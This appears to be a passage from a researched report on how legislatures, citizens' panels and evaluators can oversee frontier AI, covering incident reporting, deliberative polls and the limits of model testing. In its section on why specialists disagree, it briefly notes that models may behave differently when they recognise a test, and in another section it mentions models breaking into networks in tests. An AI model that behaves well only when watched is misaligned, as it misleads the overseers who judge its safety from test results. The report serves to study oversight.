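OpenAI has faced no penalty, but the inquiry did influence policy. Six days after the hearing, the committee urged the Prime Minister to place independent experts inside AI companies. In November the government announced its plan for compulsory evaluations and incident reports, and said the plan was in line with the committee's advice. Public anger about Medicare might have led to a similar plan without an inquiry, though perhaps a less detailed one.

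### Remedies, and whom the public must trust

The quickest remedy is a closed briefing, in which a company or agency tells a few legislators what it will not say in public. The draft Tech FUTURES Act allows for classified briefings. But the briefer can leave things out, and legislators who notice a gap cannot ask an outside expert about it. The public has to trust the briefer to be complete and the legislators to object if they hear something alarming. At a minimum, the legislature should publish who briefed whom, when and on what subject, and release a transcript once the reason for secrecy no longer applies.

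A committee with security clearance can do more, because it can return to a subject and employ its own cleared staff. One example is Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament. It sees secret material, and the Prime Minister can require it to leave sensitive passages out of its published reports. The public must trust the members not to grow too close to the agencies they oversee. This is easier to check if the opposition has seats, members can publish dissents, and reports mark where the government has cut text. For frontier AI, such a committee would also need the power to demand developers' documents, because security clearance does not give it access to a company's files.

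Another approach is to publish a summary and restrict the details to an annex. Readers then have to trust the author to summarise the annex fairly, and whoever approves the cuts to remove only what is dangerous. Somebody with access to both versions can check that the summary is fair, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. It is harder to check that the cuts were necessary, but OTA at least used to print the contents list of the missing chapters, so readers knew what had been left out. Australia's rapid review disclosed less, publishing only recommendations, which do not show what the agencies examined. Governments should have to review an annex after a year or two, since much of its information about AI will be out of date by then.

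Whistleblower channels matter most when a company does not want to disclose an incident. An OpenAI employee who knew about the Medicare breach in August could have told Australia's AI Safety Institute up to four weeks before the official email. But that employee would have needed protection under both American and Australian law, and probably a release from a confidentiality agreement. The public must trust the office that receives reports to investigate them and protect whistleblowers. The office should publish how many reports it gets and what it does about them, and employees it ignores should be able to go to a parliamentary committee. Because an employee may misunderstand an incident or hold a grudge, the office also needs a right to see the company's records.

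If incident reports are mandatory, the public does not have to rely on anyone having the courage to come forward. OpenAI supports mandatory reports in principle but would not commit to a deadline when Singapore asked for immediate notice. Its chief global affairs officer said that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to hear at once. A law could require both a short notice within two days of discovery and a full report some weeks later. OpenAI's notice to New South Wales suggests that two days is feasible. The government would also need to provide a staffed address, since the Medicare email sat unread for almost 36 hours.

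Companies may report less if each report exposes them to a fine. The Australian committee therefore recommended barring regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still impose penalties based on their own investigations. This is a sensible exchange, provided that failing to report remains punishable. The Australian government's November announcement did not mention such protection, though Piper Alderman had noted earlier that the government's rapid review recommended exploring ways to support people who report incidents and near misses.

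A company can report only what it notices, which weakens any reporting duty. The public has to trust the company to look, and one that searches its logs carelessly will have a cleaner record than one that searches them well. Evaluators inside the company could check how well it searches by examining a random sample of logs themselves. The committee's final report recommends giving evaluators "employee-like access", which would let them do this. The regulator could also compare companies' reports with reports from the organisations that the companies' agents attacked.

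A citizens' panel has the least access, but it could question experts who have seen the secret evidence. Suppose a panel is considering when a developer should have to delay a release. It asks whether the latest model can take over a hospital's network without human help. A cleared expert answers that the model did so in most tests on networks with weak defences, but not on well-defended ones, and declines to explain how. The panel can decide what level of risk it would accept without seeing the attack code.

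But the panel would depend heavily on one expert's choice of words. "In most tests" could mean 11 out of 20 or 19 out of 20, and an expert who works for the developer may prefer that phrase to the exact number. The organisers could ask two experts to answer separately in writing, one of them nominated by the developer's critics. OTA did something similar for its missile-defence study. Its advisory panel included executives from defence contractors and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had publicly argued that nobody could make the system's software trustworthy. A third person with clearance could later compare the experts' answers with the evidence and publish any serious discrepancy. If the experts refused to answer a question the panel considered essential, it could name the question in its report and decline to give a verdict.

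## Technical complexity: who is able to judge

If a developer gave a legislature all its information about a new model, most members could not tell whether a test was well designed or a log was complete. They might still be able to judge whether the developer should release the model, because only part of that decision is technical.

### One question in three parts

A decision to release a model with strong cyber skills depends on a measurement, a forecast and a judgment of acceptable risk.

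| | Example | Competence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How often does the model break into a test network? | Building realistic networks, running the model properly, statistics | Testing institutes, developers, some independent evaluators |
| Forecast | How many more hospitals would criminals shut down in the year after release? | Knowledge of models, criminals and hospitals, and practice in checking old predictions | Nobody has all of it; security agencies, hospital IT managers and insurers each have some |
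| Acceptable risk | Is that danger worth accepting for the help defenders would get? | Understanding what different people stand to gain or lose | Citizens and their representatives |

Suppose forecasters agree that release carries a 5 percent chance of a serious attack. Someone who thinks the attack would be 10 times as bad as the benefits are good should favour release, because the expected harm is half the benefit (0.05 × 10 = 0.5), while someone who thinks it would be 50 times as bad should oppose release, because the expected harm is 2.5 times the benefit. Better tests could change the 5 percent estimate, but they wouldn't help decide between 10 and 50. A cyber specialist who calls a model "safe to release" is therefore making a value judgment as well as a technical one.

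The sum also leaves out who gains and who loses. If hospitals bear the losses while software companies get most of the benefits, a hospital may reasonably object to a release that looks worthwhile overall.

### What lay people learn

The best evidence on how well lay people can learn about AI comes from deliberative polls. Organisers survey a sample of people, give them briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Many also survey a control group that does not take part, to see how much opinions would have changed anyway.

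*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the forum about chatbots that Meta and Stanford held in 2023. A polling firm found 5,476 interested people in four countries. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to a weekend of online discussion and kept the rest as controls. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this division as random. 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 controls completed both surveys.

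Participants answered five factual questions before and after the event. The briefing material contained all the answers. Three of the questions show the range of results:

| Share of correct answers, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a chatbot's "hallucinations" are | 25.3 → 32.7% | 39.5 → 60.0% | 29.1 → 45.5% | 34.0 → 49.6% |
| How chatbots work | 38.2 → 36.5% | 43.9 → 49.4% | 40.5 → 46.8% | 29.5 → 37.3% |
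| What data language models train on | 22.9 → 27.3% | 27.7 → 41.3% | 12.9 → 21.2% | 19.5 → 24.4% |

Participants in four countries answered the same five questions before and after the event, which gives 20 results. Scores rose in 19 of them, but in 16, fewer than half the participants answered correctly even after the event. The scores cover only participants, so some of the gain may come from answering the same questions twice.

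People who still don't know after a weekend what data a language model learns from can't check a cyber test, but they didn't need to know that to decide whether a chatbot may use their past conversations without telling them. Support for allowing this fell compared with the controls, by 1.1 points on an 11-point scale in Brazil, 0.6 in the United States and 0.5 in Spain. Across all the proposals that Chang and colleagues compare, 30 of 144 changes were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about seven.

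The event may not explain all of this difference. Only 39 percent of the people invited took part, while 74 percent of the controls answered the second survey. The organisers weighted the results for age, gender and education, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to changing their minds.

A Norwegian poll in 2022 had a similar design. It asked people whether the authorities should use AI in settling refugees, in parole decisions, and in choosing which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, 2024). According to its supplement, the study had 118 participants and 89 controls. Participants' support for the three uses rose by about 0.8 to 1 point more than the controls' on a seven-point scale.

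Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI also rose by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while the controls' ratings hardly changed. Self-ratings are a weak measure, because people can feel better informed without being so. Graduates were also over-represented, making up 61 percent of participants but 37 percent of the random sample from which the organisers recruited them.

People in a group may change their answers simply to fit in. Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of something better in the 2023 forum and in an earlier one that Meta held on the metaverse, with 6,342 people in 32 countries. They used a measure called Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of people before and after the event. In its simplest form:

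τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8. If they all move towards the middle, to 4, 4.5, 5.5 and 6, their order is unchanged and τ is 1. If the first person moves from 2 to 7 and the others don't change their ratings, two of the six pairs change order and τ falls to (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33. Participants had a lower τ than the controls on 97 percent of the questions in the earlier forum and 93 percent in 2023, so they did more than drift towards the average.

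People can also change places because they are confused, so a low τ does not prove that anyone reasoned well. Goyal and colleagues therefore examined transcripts from 116 groups that had discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 2021. Groups tended to move towards positions that speakers had supported, and the link was stronger where speakers justified their views well. New information did not strengthen the link in the same way. An AI model rated the 6,232 statements, and the researchers note that their analysis does not establish cause and effect. Still, the results are roughly what one would hope to see if people were weighing reasons.

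None of these polls asked whether a company should release a frontier model. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a later American poll about Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people, for instance in housing and health care. The evidence supports giving lay people a part in judging what risk is acceptable, but not asking them to measure a model's skills or forecast its effects.

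### Whether experts steer the result

Norwegian participants became more favourable to AI after hearing from experts. In Meta's forum, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the country. Arnesen, Tai and Serban treat greater optimism as a known effect of deliberative polls about AI in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*. Participants may have discovered that their fears were exaggerated, or the experts and the briefing may have swayed them. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with a before-and-after survey, even with a control group, because participants get the briefing, the experts and the discussion together.

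Researchers in Tanzania ran an experiment on how the country should use its natural gas. They polled a national sample of 2,000 people and brought 400 of them together for two days of videos, small-group discussions and questions to experts, according to IGC, a research centre that works on economic growth. To test the effect of information separately, they also gave some people information without the event. Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017), in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, found that information alone had no significant effect. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no sign that facilitators or other group members had distorted the results.

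This is good evidence that briefing papers alone do not decide the outcome. It is weaker evidence about the influence of the experts, who were part of the event. Participants became more willing to sell gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home, as many economists would have advised. But the event also strengthened their wish to spend the gas money quickly, which cautious economists often advise against, so participants did not simply adopt the experts' opinions.

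A better test for AI would randomly assign each group to one of two panels of expert witnesses, one nominated by the developer and the other by its critics, and compare the groups' conclusions. A cheaper method is to add a survey of participants between the briefing and the discussion, as the organisers of a South Korean poll on nuclear reactors did in 2017.

Organisers mostly rely on vetting instead. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, run in partnership with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Outside academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing for balance, and some of them then served as expert panellists. Meta's 2023 forum had a similar overlap between reviewers and panellists. This vetting should catch false statements, but if the reviewers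 overlooked an argument, the experts' answers will probably omit it too.

### Expertise in legislatures

Legislators have more power than a citizens' panel but may not know more about the technology. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff often come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI". He thinks the shortage of technical talent is worst on the right, which matters because most laws will still need Republican votes.

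Pay explains much of the shortage. Many of the people who understand frontier AI best work for the companies that build it, which offer salaries and shares that Congress could not match. The British government exempted AISI from the usual civil service pay limits for this reason. A similar exemption would also help a congressional office, but the companies would still pay more, and legislators would have to defend paying some advisers more than they earn themselves.

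A legislature does not need to outbid OpenAI for staff. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute accepts that a public office will not attract people at the cutting edge, but argues that it can hire people who know far more than the average legislator and can point out what a lobbyist has left out. That level of expertise is the right standard for most of the work. Congress needs staff who can ask how many times a tester ran the model and whether its safeguards were on. A separate institute can do the testing.

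Zach Graves, who has long argued for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), estimates that an equivalent office would cost nearly $100 million a year today. The latest request to Congress was for $6 million. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, though only part of this concerned AI.

Members don't have enough staff of their own, so they rely on company briefings. Hammond's example is the chip maker Nvidia, which employs many chip experts and makes its money selling chips. Its engineers may well be right about how a chip works, but the company has an obvious interest in what they say about restricting sales.

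Fellowships also help. The Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places them in members' offices. Hammond's foundation trains people who already work in politics, and it co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics complain that such programmes often have links to the technology industry. Kosar broadly supports them but asks why Congress relies on fellows when it could hire such people itself.

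Fellows who hope to work for a developer afterwards have the same conflict of interest as engineers on loan from industry, whoever pays for the fellowship. Congress could reduce the problem by publishing who funds each fellow and keeping fellows from working on bills that affect their funders. But Congress would still lose their expertise when the fellowships ended, so permanent posts are a better use of public money.

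### Why specialists disagree

Specialists often disagree about what a test shows, so hiring them does not produce a single answer. Once a model passes all of a test, that test cannot measure how much better the next model is. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, solved AISI's hardest network in all 12 attempts. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, may contain mistakes. If the answer key is wrong for 10 percent of the questions, a perfect model will score about 90 percent, and a model that scores 97 percent has probably seen the key. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test is only weak evidence of good behaviour in use.

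Small samples also leave room for disagreement. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true rate of 74 percent, which would produce that result about 3 percent of the time.

An assessment should report this uncertainty separately for the measurement, the forecast and the judgment of risk. The following example uses a real test result and an invented forecast.

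| | Too vague | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "The model can take over company networks." | "The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Its true success rate on this network is probably between 7 and 65 percent. The network had no active defenders." |
| Forecast | "Release could lead to attacks on hospitals." | "Five of our seven specialists see a 10 to 30 percent chance that criminals will use the model to shut down a hospital within a year. Two put it below 5 percent because they expect the safeguards to hold." |
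| Acceptable risk | "The risk is acceptable." | "Release helps defenders find flaws sooner and exposes hospitals to more attacks. Parliament has to decide whether that is a fair exchange." |

Percentages are useful because two specialists can both sign a sentence containing "probably" when one means 55 percent and the other 95. They also let an office score forecasts later. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. A 20 percent forecast that a hospital will shut down scores 0.04 if none does and 0.64 if one does. After several years the office would know whose forecasts deserve more weight.

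Sceptics have a point when they object that a figure such as 20 percent implies more precision than anyone has, especially for disasters so rare that there may never be an outcome to check it against. Publishing the range of estimates, the reasons and the dissent makes the figure less misleading. Leaving the figure out would make the specialists' uncertainty harder to see.

### AI tools in assessment offices

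An office that is short of specialists might use AI to do some of the work. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) tried using AI to clear its backlog of bill summaries. According to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*, CRS tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity.

The result is less damning than it sounds. If summaries must meet all four standards to pass, and 41 percent meet each one independently of the others, only 2.8 percent (0.41⁴) will pass. Some of the failures may have been usable first drafts. The two-year trial almost certainly included models that are now out of date. Karen Donfried, the director of CRS, was also asking Congress for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and AI developers. CRS plans to test five AI products in the 2027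 fiscal year, including ChatGPT and Claude.

Even so, the trial is a reason not to assume that a model with impressive technical skills can advise a legislature. A tester can see at once whether a model has broken into a network, but checking whether a summary is objective takes a person who has read the bill, which uses up much of the time the model saves. Many congressional staff use AI anyway, and one member's amendment summary reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it.

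The German parliament's office, TAB, has tried AI on a wider range of tasks. Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) describe several pilot projects in *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*. In one, a model running on local computers searched social media, magazines and newspapers for topics that might matter later. In others, staff built chatbots to help with research on new subjects and to explain science to the public. Riousset and colleagues found that the output varied in quality, but they have not published accuracy measurements, so their experience is weaker evidence than the CRS trial.

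Searching for topics is a sensible place to start, because a researcher can discard a bad suggestion in seconds. Mistakes in a literature review are harder to spot, particularly when the model has left out a relevant study.

Riousset and colleagues also worry about depending on providers whose commercial interests may conflict with independent research. The conflict would be most direct if an office used a developer's model to help assess that developer, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. An office could repeat the task with a competitor's model and have staff check a random sample of the model's work by hand.

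An office also cannot use AI in place of a citizens' panel. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to use AI agents to recreate the South Korean poll on nuclear reactors. The researchers built the agents from the survey records of real respondents and matched them to the panel by sex, age and initial opinion. The agents still failed to reproduce the panel's starting opinions or the way those opinions changed. Agents that debated one another were not consistently closer to the real panel than agents that reasoned alone.
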